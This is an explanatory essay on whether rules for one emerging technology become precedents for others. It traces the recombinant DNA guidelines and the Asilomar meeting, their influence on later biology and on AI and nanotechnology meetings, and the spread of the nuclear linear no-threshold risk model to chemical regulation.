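# Do regulations on one emerging technology create precedents for regulating others?

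## What would count as one technology's rules setting a precedent for another?

Governments mostly regulate new technologies one at a time, with a separate law or agency for each. The people who argue over those rules usually also argue about the next technology, saying that today's decision will bind or embolden whoever has to decide later. A regulatory precedent, in this sense, is a rule for one technology, or a decision not to make a rule, that affects a later decision about another technology. Regulatory spillover is the resulting change in how governments treat the later technology.

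Opponents of a restriction usually present the claim as a slippery-slope warning that restricting one technology will lead to restrictions on others. In 1977 the US Senate was considering a bill to license laboratories that worked with recombinant DNA, then a new technique for joining genes from different organisms, and to fine violators up to $10,000 a day. "We are moving into a precedent-making area," the molecular geneticist Norton Zinder told a Senate hearing, as Time's *Doomsday* reported that year. Zinder meant government control of a field of research, which he likened to past attempts by churches and states to control thought. Other biologists called the bill "only the tip of the iceberg" of a campaign to control genetics and neighbouring fields, according to Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*, an article hostile to the bill. Scientists who faced the licences had an interest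 in making this argument, but a government lawyer used similar language. *Letter from Norman J. Latker to Holders of HEW Institutional Patent Agreements*, a circular from the federal health department, called the Senate bill "precedent setting" because researchers would have to register their projects before starting them, even with private money.

Supporters of regulation make the reverse claim, that leaving one technology unregulated will let others escape regulation too. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, a form of pre-emption, where national law displaces state law on the same subject. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2025), reviewed a sample of state laws in five policy areas and concluded that the moratorium's broad wording also put rules on social media algorithms and data privacy at risk. The Senate defeated the moratorium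 in July (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). In December Butler (2025), head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, warned in *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist* that House bills on children's online safety contained pre-emption clauses broad enough to void state privacy laws.

The claim that needs testing is that a decision about one technology changed a later decision about a different one. Two objections to the AI moratorium made broader claims. A document on the Senate Commerce Committee's website objected that the moratorium's definition of AI took in nearly all software. If so, one rule would have covered many technologies on the day it passed, which isn't precedent because no later decision would have followed from it. Another objection, in the Senate Commerce Committee's *10 More Organizations, 10 More Reasons to Oppose 10-Year AI Moratorium*, was that pre-emption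 would set a dangerous precedent "for the future of AI", which concerns later decisions about the same technology.

### The technologies

Three of the technologies people cite most often are biological. Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have joined from different organisms and put to work inside a living cell, a technique that dates from the early 1970s. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research, was the first to regulate it, with guidelines that bound federally funded laboratories from June 1976. Genetically modified organisms (GMOs) are the plants, animals and microbes that such techniques produce, and the public argument about them has mostly concerned food crops. The NIH guidelines were also the first rules to cover GMOs, and they forbade releasing them into the environment. In 1986 the US government divided responsibility for GMO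 products among three existing agencies, and in 1990 the European Community adopted a directive on releases.

A gene drive is a stretch of DNA that passes to more than the usual half of an organism's offspring, so it can spread through a wild population, such as mosquitoes. Existing GMO rules covered the first laboratory work in the 2010s. In 2018, the member countries of the Convention on Biological Diversity, a 1992 treaty, agreed on conditions for any release.

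The US Congress put atomic energy under a new Atomic Energy Commission in 1946, and a second act in 1954 let private companies run nuclear reactors under the commission's licences. The Chicago Convention of 1944, the founding treaty of modern civil aviation, required special permission to fly pilotless aircraft over another country. National aviation authorities later wrote operating rules for civilian drones. Australia's was among the earliest to do so, in 2002.

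"Crypto" means both encryption and cryptocurrency, which share some mathematics but little else. Encryption scrambles a message so that only the holder of a key can read it. The US government first controlled it as a munition, limiting its export during the Cold War. Cryptocurrency, which began with Bitcoin in 2009, is digital money whose users keep a shared ledger without a bank. One of its first regulators was the US Treasury's financial-crimes bureau, which in 2013 applied its existing rules for money transmitters to cryptocurrency exchanges.

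### Six things that people call precedent

In the strictest sense, the one lawyers use, a precedent is a court ruling about one technology that a later court or legislature applies to another. *Structuring Techlaw* (Crootof and Ard, 2021) describes a 2014 case in which a federal court in New York applied case law on newspapers to the search engine Baidu. An inherited rule is an existing law that covers a new technology without anyone rewriting it. *Mapping the Regulatory Landscape for New Technologies* (Kreps, 2024) notes, for example, that the US Copyright Act of 1976 now supplies the test for whether AI companies may train models on other people's writing. A borrowed tool is a regulatory device taken from one field and used in another. In 2017, for example, the legal scholar Andrew Tutt proposed "an FDA for algorithms", borrowing the drug regulator's power to demand proof of safety before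 sale.

The other three uses are looser. A political precedent is an earlier decision that people use to argue that a similar one is normal, possible or due. *Harvard Expert* (Farrar, 2026) reports that Alexander Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argued this way when he called for governments to regulate AI like any other technology. A warning case is an earlier regime that later rule-makers deliberately avoid repeating. *Regulating Nanotechnology Via Analogy, Pt. 1* (McCray, 2013) recounts how the chemist Vicki Colvin offered one to Congress in 2003. She warned that nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of billionths of a metre, could go from "wow into yuck" and then bankrupt, as genetically modified food had. The last kind of precedent is an organisation that outlasts its first dispute, as campaign groups, agencies and industry lobbies can. McCray gives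 the example of the ETC Group, a small Canadian campaign that had fought genetically modified food and published an attack on nanotechnology in January 2003.

Some of these kinds of precedent are easier to trace than others. Court rulings, statutes and borrowed tools leave texts that anyone can compare. A warning case may leave almost no record, because a legislature that has learned to avoid a rule does not write that rule into law. A campaign group brings its staff, donors and ways of arguing to a new subject, and may affect the outcome without anybody mentioning the old subject.

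### Inheritance and analogy

Inheritance is probably the most common of the six and attracts the least notice. The legal scholar Elen Stokes wrote of "inherited regulation" in a 2012 article on nanotechnology, a field that people often described as lawless. Stokes and Bowman (2012) note in *Looking Back to the Future of Regulating New Technologies* that a member of the European Parliament had called consumer products containing nanomaterials "virtually unregulated". Stokes argued that a technology is regulated even if the legislature passes no special law for it, because general law on safety, health and the environment already applies. Lingnau (2025) explains in *Does Regulating Emerging Technologies Promote Innovation?* that inheritance brings a new technology under rules from its earliest stage without anyone having to draft them, but that the technology takes on the weaknesses of the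 old provisions along with their strengths.

Ngarize, Makuch and Pereira (2013), in *The Case for Regulating Nanotechnologies*, found that governments in the leading industrial countries took this course with nanotechnology, relying mainly on existing environmental and safety law. According to Bowman, Stokes and Trump, in *Advanced materials and modified mosquitoes*, regulators usually ask first whether a new product falls within an existing framework, and only then whether that framework is adequate. This order helps explain why governments relied on the law they had.

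Asquer and Krachkovskaya, in *Uncertainty, institutions and regulatory responses to emerging technologies*, model this as a repeating cycle. Developers work on the technology and launch applications. Regulators apply their existing rules, assess the effects and adjust the rules, which then apply to the next round of applications. The cycle usually ends in a stable regime, but sometimes a reform interrupts it and replaces the old institutions. Their case study is CRISPR, a gene-editing technique introduced in 2012, when there were already many rules on genetic modification.

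Kreps thinks the same holds for American technology law in general. Congress wrote the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 because no existing statute dealt with nuclear weapons, but she thinks such cases are rare. Social media, for example, developed under the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which predates it. Some writers recommend trying existing laws first, including Chisholm (2026) in *Before Regulating AI, Try the Laws We Already Have*.

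Old rules do not automatically extend to a new technology, though, because somebody has to decide whether they fit. In 1916 a federal court in Montana held that a statute allowing the government to seize wagons that carried liquor into prohibited areas did not cover automobiles. In 1978 Senators Edward Kennedy and Adlai Stevenson III asked the health department to use an existing public health law to impose the NIH guidelines on all DNA research, including private work. The department opposed the idea, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA*.

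Crootof and Ard explain that lawyers make such decisions by analogy, and that the analogy has to rest on what they call legally salient characteristics, the traits that matter for the rule in question. A wagon and a car both have four wheels, which is relevant to a law on axles but not to one on speed. What a car "is like" therefore depends on the particular rule and its purpose, and two honest judges who read that purpose differently will choose different comparisons.

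Whether existing law is applied to a new technology also depends partly on how the question is framed. Asking whether the ride-sharing company Uber is more like a taxi firm or a data company leads to one body of existing law or the other, while asking whether Uber resembles anything at all naturally leads to the conclusion that it needs a new law. Crootof and Ard observe that advocates pick whichever question suits them.

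An early classification can also become hard to change. Whether officials treat a cryptocurrency as a currency, a security or a commodity decides which rules apply now, but it also rewards some designs over others, so the technology may grow to fit the category. Crootof and Ard call this analogical entrenchment. It is one of the more plausible ways for a rule to set a precedent, because the first decision can influence later regulators even if they don't find it persuasive, once people have built around it.

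### Four grades of evidence

Suppose, then, that somebody says the rules on one technology set a precedent for another. The evidence can be of four grades.

Resemblance is the lowest standard for precedent. The NIH guidelines of 1976 sorted experiments into four levels of physical containment, from ordinary laboratory precautions up to sealed rooms with airlocks and showers, and the European Union's AI Act likewise sorts AI systems by risk. The likeness proves very little, because matching precautions to danger is an obvious idea that two committees could reach independently.

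The second grade is citation, which requires the people who made the later decision to mention the earlier one. Marchant, Sylvester and Abbott were advising rule-makers when they looked to earlier technologies for lessons on nanotechnology in *What Does the History of Technology Regulation Teach Us about Nano Oversight?*, and Colvin was a witness. Neither case shows that any official acted on the comparison.

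Even a decision-maker's citation of another technology's rules is weak evidence of a precedent, because the analogy may come after the decision. Crootof and Ard argue that whoever wins the "battle of analogies" often wins the case, so lawyers have reason to push comparisons that are incomplete or misleading. Their best example is a 2014 Supreme Court case about Aereo, a company that rented out small antennas so that subscribers could record broadcast television and watch it over the internet. Aereo's lawyers compared the service to a home antenna and a video recorder, which earlier rulings had allowed. The majority compared it to cable television and found against the company. The dissent compared it to a copy shop that gives its customers a library card. All three comparisons were partly accurate, and we can't tell from the published opinions whether the cable analogy led the majority to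 its ruling or was chosen to justify it.

A citation of an earlier technology's rules is stronger evidence of a precedent if it appears in working papers written before the options narrowed, or if the official followed the earlier case to a plainly inconvenient conclusion, than if it appears in a speech on the day the law passes.

Copying, the third grade, means that the later rule takes text or design from the earlier one. This is much better evidence of contact, since long strings of identical wording do not arise by chance. But it doesn't show whether the drafters would have passed some rule anyway and copied only to save time. A copied rule may also have little effect. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 and a protocol of 1936 put submarines under the rules for surface warships, which could not sink a merchant vessel without first making its passengers and crew safe. Submarines have no room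 for passengers, and navies widely ignored the requirement in the Second World War, Crootof and Ard note, though it technically still binds the states that signed.

The highest grade is a decision that would probably have gone differently without the earlier one. The evidence for this has to be indirect: an early draft that changed after someone raised the older case, a close vote, or a comparison with a place that lacked the earlier rule. CRISPR comes close to offering such a comparison. In 2018 the European Court of Justice held that organisms made with the newer editing techniques fall under the EU's GMO directive, without which the court would have had nothing to apply. That same year, the US Department of Agriculture said it would not regulate edited plants that conventional breeding could also have produced. The EU and the US had inherited different rules, and they reached different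 results on the same technique.

Even this comparison doesn't rule out a common cause, a third factor that leads to rules on both technologies without either affecting the other. Europe may have regulated GMOs and CRISPR strictly for the same reason, that its public and political class were more cautious about altering genes. In the CRISPR case, the court relied on the directive's text, which makes a direct link hard to deny, but most cases have no such document.

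A common cause, such as Americans' distrust of technology companies, can easily be mistaken for precedent. Trust in the technology sector fell to 57 percent in 2021, more than 20 points below 2012, according to Kreps, who describes AI as emerging amid that backlash. A legislature that restricted social media and then AI in those years might seem to be following its own precedent when it was only responding to public opinion. The 2025 fight over pre-emption raises the same doubt. Butler describes congressional leaders who wanted to displace state laws on both AI and privacy. If they wanted both from the start, displacing the AI laws would not be what caused them to displace the privacy laws. Distinguishing precedent from a common cause requires comparisons across many technologies, or at least evidence that the later decision changed when the earlier one came up.

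In warning cases, the later rule-makers were trying not to repeat something, so their rules should look unlike the old ones, and searching for resemblance or copying will miss the influence. The evidence has to come from what they said they were avoiding, preferably at the time and in private, and from the options they dropped.

### Related and unrelated technologies

A spillover is more surprising when the two technologies have less in common. Gene therapy, the treatment of disease by altering a patient's genes, uses recombinant DNA. When the first proposals for it arrived, there were already NIH guidelines, a committee that ran them and scientists who understood them. The spread of rules within a family of technologies can easily meet the highest grade of evidence, but it provides little evidence about the claim that Zinder and his successors have made. Asquer and Krachkovskaya argue that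 new technologies generally begin at the edges of existing ones, where regulation already exists. Some spread within families is therefore close to inevitable.

Nuclear power and chemicals, by contrast, share no core technique, and different laws and agencies govern them. If a chemicals regulator adopted a rule because the nuclear regulator had one, somebody had to propose borrowing it and persuade others that it suited chemicals. Borrowing between such unrelated technologies is the hard test of the precedent claim, and the relevant one for anyone who fears or hopes that restricting one technology will weaken resistance to restricting the rest.

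It can be hard to tell whether two technologies are related, because the answer depends on how they are described. People have compared encryption to a car, a language, a house and a safe, and each comparison relates it to different technologies. McCray found the same problem with nanotechnology in the early 2000s, when people could not agree whether it was a technique, a class of materials, a kind of product or a whole industry. Each definition led to a different historical analogy and a different idea of how to regulate it. A workable test is whether existing law or an existing agency covered the new technology before anyone made a decision about it. By that test, nanotechnology was related to chemicals, since European chemical safety law already covered nanomaterials as chemicals, but not to genetically modified food, a comparison that entered the debate only because scientists and campaigners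 made it.

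## Did the recombinant DNA rules of the 1970s shape later rules?

Biologists restricted recombinant DNA research before any government did. In July 1973, scientists at a conference on nucleic acids discussed how easily they could now join DNA from unrelated species, and voted to ask the US National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards. In July 1974, members of the committee it appointed published a letter asking colleagues around the world to defer certain experiments voluntarily until somebody had assessed the dangers or found a way to contain them. They also called for an international meeting and asked NIH to set up an advisory committee, which it did that October.

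The Asilomar meeting on recombinant DNA took place in February 1975 at a conference centre on the California coast. The organisers, led by the biochemist Paul Berg, brought together 155 people, including 21 from the news media. According to Berg, Baltimore and colleagues' *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, the participants debated a draft statement on the last day and voted on amendments by show of hands. The final version appeared that June in *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975). Its main principle was that the strength of containment should match an experiment's estimated risk. Most work could resume on those terms, but a few experiments had to wait, including any with DNA from highly dangerous microbes and any that grew more than ten litres of a culture able to make something harmful.

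NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (1976) noted that scientists who ignored the Asilomar statement faced no sanction, and predicted that compliance, then high, would decline. The new NIH committee met immediately after Asilomar, temporarily adopted its recommendations and spent the rest of 1975 writing its own version. It ended up with three rival drafts, compared them line by line and voted on each item. NIH released the resulting Guidelines for Research Involving Recombinant DNA Molecules on 23 June 1976 and published them in the Federal Register on 7 July.

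The guidelines were much stricter than the Asilomar statement. For example, putting a harmless piece of the monkey virus SV40 into a bacterium went from the lowest level of containment to one of the two highest. NIH had also considered refusing to fund any recombinant DNA work, but rejected the idea partly because of the precedent it would set, arguing that interference with free inquiry in one area often inhibits "the vitality of other aspects of society". Zinder made much the same argument against the Senate bill a year later.

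### How the guidelines worked

The rules required researchers to judge how dangerous an experiment might be, mainly from the source of the foreign DNA. Primate DNA ranked highest because it was most likely to carry viruses or genes that could act in people, and plant DNA ranked much lower. This judgement determined the levels of physical and biological containment. Physical containment had four levels, from P1, the least strict, to P4. Biological containment meant using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory, and it had three levels. At the middle level, EK2, the inserted DNA could have no more than a one in 100 million chance of surviving in a natural environment.

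Every experiment needed both physical and biological containment. *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (Singer, 1977) gives the example of cloning random fragments of bird DNA, which required level P3 physical containment and level EK2 biological containment. If the researcher first purified the wanted fragment to 99 percent and showed that it contained no harmful genes, either requirement fell by one level.

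Each institution had to appoint a biohazard committee, the forerunner of today's institutional biosafety committee, to certify its laboratories and staff every year. NIH's grant reviewers checked the researcher's estimate of the hazard while they judged the science. The national committee, later called the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC), reviewed the difficult cases and vetted the weakened bacteria. NIH's power to enforce these rules came from its control of its own grants. By January 1977 four other federal bodies, including the Defense Department, had said they would hold their grantees to the same rules, but companies still did not have to follow them.

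NIH soon relaxed the rules. About 80 percent of studies used a single laboratory strain of the gut bacterium *E. coli*, and in early 1980 many of the researchers who used it no longer had to send NIH the details of their experiments, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982). NIH lowered its physical containment requirements that November, and in July 1981 the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) voted to exempt work with the strain. The guidelines are still in force and now also cover synthetic DNA. Compliance is mandatory at every institution with NIH money for such work, according to the University of Oregon's *Guide to the NIH Guidelines* (2026).

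### Where the containment levels came from

The four physical levels were borrowed from earlier schemes, which the guidelines list. The Center for Disease Control, the federal public health agency, sorted disease-causing microbes by hazard and associated them with four levels of precaution. The National Cancer Institute had three levels for research on tumour viruses, and Asilomar had proposed four. Singer, who had helped organise Asilomar, wrote that the cabinets, airlocks and low-pressure rooms were also "not new", since laboratories already used them for known pathogens. The best-documented spillover in this history was therefore into the recombinant DNA rules, from an older field with real infections to a newer one whose dangers were still hypothetical. It meets the third grade, copying, which the drafters acknowledged.

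A later rule with four levels of containment may not derive from the recombinant DNA guidelines. Laboratories today work to biosafety levels 1 to 4, which resemble the guidelines' P1 to P4. But *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories*, the federal manual that sets out those levels, credits its four-part format to the Centers for Disease Control's hazard booklet, in use since 1969. Biological containment would be better evidence of the guidelines' influence, because the drafters devised it for recombinant DNA.

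### Copies abroad

NIH wanted other countries to follow its guidelines. It listed influence on foreign organisations among their aims, and it issued them before finishing the environmental review partly so that scientists outside its control would accept them sooner. West Germany did follow them. Its research ministry appointed an expert committee in 1976, which based its draft on the American guidelines, according to *Biologische Sicherheit bei der Nutzung der Gentechnik*, a report for the German parliament by Gloede, Bechmann and colleagues (1993). The German guidelines took effect in 1978 and had a similar gap, since they bound only state institutions. The ministry considered a law that would also cover private laboratories but dropped the idea in 1981. The guidelines went through five revisions before parliament passed the Genetic Engineering Act of 1990.

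Other countries wrote guidelines without copying NIH's. Ludlow, Falck-Zepeda and Smyth date Australia's to 1975, before NIH had finished its own (*Risk-appropriate, science-based innovation regulations are important*). A British working party reported in June 1976, the same month as NIH, and Singer describes its rules as similar to NIH's but developed independently. The British rules defined the lower levels of containment somewhat more strictly and banned no experiments outright. Germany plainly copied NIH's design, but it would probably have had some kind of guidelines in any case, since countries that didn't copy NIH also regulated after following the same debate among scientists.

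In 1986 the OECD, a group of industrial democracies, published recommendations called *Recombinant DNA Safety Considerations*. Its experts drew on a decade of national guidelines, including the NIH's, and extended the principle of matching containment to risk from laboratories to factories. They also concluded that there was no scientific basis for special legislation on recombinant DNA. Four years later, European Community lawmakers adopted the OECD's technical vocabulary but ignored this main political advice, passing one directive on contained use and another on releases.

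The ten-litre limit is a small piece of evidence that rule-makers worked from one another's texts. Scientists at Asilomar recommended postponing work with harmful products in volumes above ten litres, and NIH kept the figure. The European directive of 1990 then used ten litres as its example of the "small scale" that separated research from industrial work. Although ten is a round number, it is hard to believe that successive rules on the same subject repeated it by accident. The directive used the figure for a different purpose, which suggests that rule-makers kept the number without the original reason for it.

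These are all fairly strong cases of copying, but within one technology. They show that a detailed early text can spread easily when other governments face the same problem at the same time.

### The rest of biology

The RAC extended its oversight to gene therapy in the 1980s. It wrote a list of points that applicants had to address, discussed each proposal in public, and approved the first treatment trial in 1990. This comes close to the highest grade of evidence that the 1970s rules shaped later ones, because the Food and Drug Administration already regulated experimental treatments and would otherwise have reviewed gene therapy alone, mostly in private. NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research* (1996) records a proposal to abolish the committee. NIH kept it but gave up the power to approve trials, and in 2019 it ended the RAC's case-by-case reviews and made it a general advisory body on new biotechnology.

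Rules for farm research developed in a similar way. The Federal Register (1994) reports that in December 1986 the US Department of Agriculture announced it would write its own research guidelines for engineered plants and animals, for which NIH had no specific containment rules, and convened a working group to draft them. The department ended up contributing to NIH's guidelines instead, and in 1994 NIH added containment rules for whole plants and animals to those guidelines.

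The link to stem cells is weaker. In 2005 the National Academies, which include the Academy of Sciences, recommended that every institution working with human embryonic stem cells set up a special oversight committee. The federal government funded very little of this research at the time, so it could not impose rules through grants as NIH had done. A local committee of scientists and outsiders resembles a biosafety committee, but it equally resembles the ethics boards that already reviewed research on human subjects, so the resemblance is not enough to show that the recombinant DNA rules shaped the recommendation.

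The influence of the recombinant DNA rules is much better documented for dual-use research, meaning work that could help both medicine and a biological attack. After the anthrax letters of 2001, the National Research Council appointed a committee under the geneticist Gerald Fink. Its report, *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, named seven kinds of worrying experiment and proposed to build on the existing recombinant DNA system. Biosafety committees would screen projects locally, and an enlarged Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee would take the difficult ones. The government created a separate national board instead of enlarging that committee, but its 2014 policy required institutions to review such work locally and allowed them to use their biosafety committees for it. Terrorism explains why the United States made a dual-use policy, while the recombinant DNA system helps explain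 why so much of the review fell to committees inside universities.

Policy on screening DNA synthesis, the manufacture of DNA to order, resembles the 1976 guidelines only in using conditions on federal funding instead of a law. Federal guidance from 2010 asked companies to check orders for dangerous sequences and to check who was buying, but compliance was voluntary. In 2024 the White House science office issued a framework under which researchers with federal money would have to buy from companies that screen. Funding conditions are so common in American policy, however, that the resemblance is only weak evidence that the drafters took the idea from the 1976 guidelines.

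On 5 May 2025, the day before a stricter dual-use policy was to take effect, President Trump signed an order that halted federal funding for some research on making pathogens more dangerous. The order gave officials 120 days to replace the dual-use policy and 90 days to revise or replace the synthesis framework. The 90 days ended in August without a new framework. The old recombinant DNA guidelines remained in force into 2026.

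### Asilomar as a model for other fields

Outside biology, people have mostly borrowed from the Asilomar meeting and much less from the NIH guidelines. Nanotechnology is the exception. In 1999 the Foresight Institute, a Californian non-profit, began work on guidelines for molecular nanotechnology, then a largely theoretical plan to build machines atom by atom. Foresight cited the NIH guidelines as an example of self-regulation and noted with approval that privately funded researchers had followed them voluntarily. Its first proposed rule was that artificial replicators must not be able to copy themselves in a natural, uncontrolled environment. This applied biological containment to machines, so Foresight borrowed a specific safeguard as well as the example of self-regulation. But Foresight had no grants to withhold and no authority over anyone. Governments did not adopt its rules and relied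 mainly on existing law.

In March 2010 scientists and policy specialists met at Asilomar to discuss climate intervention, the deliberate cooling of the planet or removal of carbon dioxide from the air. The organisers said they were following the example of the 1975 conference. They used the same name and location, and they too hoped that researchers could agree on limits before governments stepped in. The conference report recommended five principles for research, including public involvement and independent assessment, but no funding agency turned them into binding conditions. These principles owed more to a set that British academics had drafted the year before than to the NIH guidelines.

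Artificial intelligence researchers have met at Asilomar at least twice. In 2009 a panel of the field's main American scientific society discussed long-term risks there, and The New York Times reported that the group had chosen the site to evoke the 1975 meeting on recombinant DNA. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, held a larger meeting at Asilomar and published 23 principles, each supported by at least 90 percent of those who voted on it. The principles do not mention recombinant DNA, but the institute borrowed the venue, the name and the idea of an expert vote from the 1975 meeting. California's legislature endorsed the principles in a 2018 resolution that imposed no duties.

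On the four-grade scale, nanotechnology reaches copying, but the copying was done by a private group with no power to make rules. The climate meeting and the 2009 AI panel reach citation, also by people outside government. The 2017 AI principles show little more than a resemblance and a shared venue, Asilomar. In none of the three fields is there a government decision that would probably have gone differently without the 1975 conference.

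Later meetings modelled on Asilomar most likely had less effect because they copied the meeting but lacked the more important part, a funder ready to act on its recommendations. NIH, which provided most of the field's money, had appointed its advisory committee four months before Asilomar. It made the recommendations stricter, made compliance a condition of its grants and kept a staff to administer the rules. Without such a funder, a meeting like Asilomar produces only a statement, and NIH itself doubted that researchers would follow a statement for long.

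### Responsible restraint or a costly scare

People who cite the 1975 Asilomar conference usually do so with approval. Scientists noticed a possible danger, paused their research, agreed on precautions and relaxed them as the evidence came in. Ludlow and colleagues praise this as regulation in proportion to risk, and think its main lesson is that rules should change when knowledge does. They also see limits to it as a model, because the scientists who drafted the first guidelines left out moral and ethical objections, and tying rules to grants has become less effective as public research funding has shrunk. Campaigners against genetic engineering are more critical of Asilomar's successors. In *The new "Spirit of Asilomar"*, Kosmehl (2025) summed up the attitude of the scientists and historians at the fiftieth-anniversary meeting as "Move fast, don't ask questions".

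The opposite view is that Asilomar was a false alarm that has burdened farming ever since. Miller (2019), in *Tales of Woe*, published by the conservative Federalist Society, calls the NIH guidelines an "unfortunate precedent" because they applied to a technique, regardless of the risk of the organism it produced. Breeders who mutated plants with radiation faced no such rules. Miller cites an industry survey that put the cost of bringing a new engineered crop trait to market at $136 million, including $35.1 million for regulatory testing and registration. Lubieniechi, Van Eenennaam and Smyth, in *Regulation of animal and plant agricultural biotechnology*, similarly write that the framework of the 1970s "morphed into" long and expensive reviews before sale.

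The critics disagree about what went wrong. Miller blames the original guidelines for regulating the process. Lubieniechi and colleagues say that the rules which grew out of Asilomar assessed products, and that other countries later adopted process-based systems. An article by Ludlow and colleagues in the same journal issue puts most of the blame on the Cartagena Protocol, a 2000 treaty on trade in modified organisms. Stuart Smyth, an agricultural economist, co-wrote both articles. The Ludlow article says the rules stayed close to the evidence for 25 years after Asilomar. If that is right, the long gap makes it less likely that the 1970s rules set the precedent for the later ones.

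Canada also poses a problem for Miller's version. It regulates plants by their traits, however they were bred, and Lubieniechi and colleagues present it as a success. Yet by their figures, multinationals developed 89 percent of the novel plants in its system, and public breeders developed only one of 147. High costs and corporate dominance can evidently arise without a rule aimed at the technique. The timing is also a problem, because NIH was dismantling much of its own regime by 1981, years before engineered crops reached the market. The Environmental Law Institute offers a common cause, recalling that there was "considerable political pressure" at the outset for rigorous review of all biotechnology products before sale. If so, farm biotechnology might have faced heavy rules even without the Asilomar conference.

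The scare reading is more convincing as an explanation of the categories that later rules use. NIH's 1976 rules applied when researchers joined DNA from different sources, and the Cartagena Protocol still singles out organisms with "a novel combination of genetic material" made by modern biotechnology. Several countries that are now loosening their rules for gene-edited crops still check first whether the plant contains foreign DNA. This looks like the entrenchment that Crootof and Ard describe. The texts make that a reasonable inference, but showing that the protocol's negotiators took the category from NIH would require their working papers.

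## Did regulatory methods built for nuclear power spread to other industries?

The recombinant DNA rules spread mostly within biology. Nuclear power is a harder test of whether rules for one technology set precedents for others, because chemical plants, oil platforms and rockets share almost no technology with a reactor. Regulators outside the nuclear industry have still applied methods like those used for nuclear power to estimate cancer risk, to make operators argue that their plants are safe, and to divide the cost of accidents too large for ordinary insurance.

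### Cancer risk at very low doses

The linear no-threshold model, or LNT, is a formula for estimating harm at doses too low to study directly. Under the model, excess risk is proportional to dose all the way down to zero, so no dose is completely safe. If one unit of dose adds a cancer risk of 1 in 100, a thousandth of a unit adds 1 in 100,000. Among a million people who each receive the smaller dose, LNT predicts ten extra cancers, while a model with a threshold above that dose predicts none. No study could detect ten extra cases in a population where roughly 200,000 people will die of cancer anyway.

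Regulators who believe that exposure is harmless below a threshold can set a limit under that threshold. Under the linear model, any limit above zero leaves some risk, so regulators have to decide how much risk to accept, or how much money to spend on reducing it.

The US National Academy of Sciences recommended the model for radiation in 1956, but only for inherited genetic damage. Its genetics panel advised limiting man-made radiation to 10 rem (a unit of dose) per person over a 30-year generation. The panel assumed that medicine already accounted for half of that, which left 5 rem, or 0.17 rem a year. The toxicologist Edward Calabrese recounts in *The Gofman-Tamplin Cancer Risk Controversy* that the Atomic Energy Commission then adopted 0.17 rem a year as its standard for public exposure from the first nuclear power plants.

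In 1969 John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, who studied radiation hazards at one of the commission's laboratories, used the same figure to predict cancers. They assumed that each rem raised the cancer rate by 1 percent, so 30 years at the limit, or 5 rem, would raise it by 5 percent. With about 280 cases a year per 100,000 Americans, that meant 14 more per 100,000, or 14,000 a year nationally. They later added cases for children's greater sensitivity and doubled the assumed increase per rem, which brought the total to 32,000. Gofman took the argument to the Senate in early 1970, and the National Academy appointed a committee to check it. The committee's 1972 report recommended the linear model for cancer as well.

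The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), then two years old, accepted the recommendation for radiation and extended it to chemicals. In May 1976 it issued interim guidelines for assessing suspected carcinogens, and its assessors used the linear model to calculate a plausible upper limit on a chemical's risk. Roy Albert, who led the agency's carcinogen assessment group, had spent much of his earlier career on radiation. This is good evidence that the method was copied between two industries with little in common.

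The highest grade is harder to establish, because chemical regulators had their own reasons to assume that no dose was safe. In 1958 Congress barred any food additive that caused cancer in animals, whatever the dose. In 1976 the statistician Kenny Crump and colleagues argued that if a chemical adds to a cancer process already under way, the extra risk at low doses will be roughly linear. Without the radiation report, the EPA might have reached a similar formula somewhat later.

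Calabrese thinks this whole chain of reasoning is unsound. He says members of the 1956 panel disagreed enormously and hid this from the public. One member's own estimates for a dose of 10 rem ranged from 100,000 to 200 million mutations. Calabrese also argues that Gofman and Tamplin misunderstood the figure they based their slope on and adjusted their assumptions to reach a total they already had in mind. Later expert committees, still using a linear model, put the risk about ten times lower. Calabrese has a position to defend, since he has long argued that small doses of radiation and many chemicals may be beneficial, an effect called hormesis. But even if he is right about the science, his history supports the claim that nuclear regulatory methods spread, because in his account a dispute that started with one proposed reactor near Minneapolis changed how the government regulates chemicals.

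The EPA's defence of the linear model rests on later evidence more than on the events of 1956 or 1970. In 2015 its radiation office told the nuclear regulator that, among known carcinogens, the case for a linear response was particularly strong for radiation. For chemicals, the agency uses the model as a default. Its 2005 guidelines apply it when scientists don't know how a substance causes cancer or when the substance damages DNA directly, and allow a different curve when there is good evidence for one. A federal appeals court enforced that exception in 2000, when it struck down the EPA's goal of zero chloroform in drinking water because the agency had kept the linear default after its own scientists concluded that chloroform probably had a threshold.

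The original radiation rules are now under more pressure than the chemical ones. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over reactor licensing from the Atomic Energy Commission in 1975, adopted the linear model as a matter of policy when it rewrote its radiation standards in 1991, while acknowledging that nobody had firmly established the effects of very low doses. In 2021 it rejected three petitions to abandon the model, noting that none of the leading scientific advisory bodies supported hormesis as a basis for regulation. In May 2025 President Trump signed *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, which called the model flawed and told the NRC to reconsider it. The order also described ALARA as flawed. Under that principle, operators must keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" even when they are already under the legal limit.

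The NRC kept the LNT model but proposed to drop the principle. It found no alternative to LNT that was ready for use and had scientific consensus behind it, according to *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?* (Pappas, 2026). Dose limits would not change, but an operator whose plant exposed the public to less than 25 millirem a year (a millirem is a thousandth of a rem) would not have to reduce the dose further. Between 25 millirem and the limit of 100, the operator could use a cost-benefit analysis to show that a reduction wasn't worth making. For workers, the proposal suggests $5,200 per rem avoided as an example of a reasonable cost, the American Institute of Physics reports.

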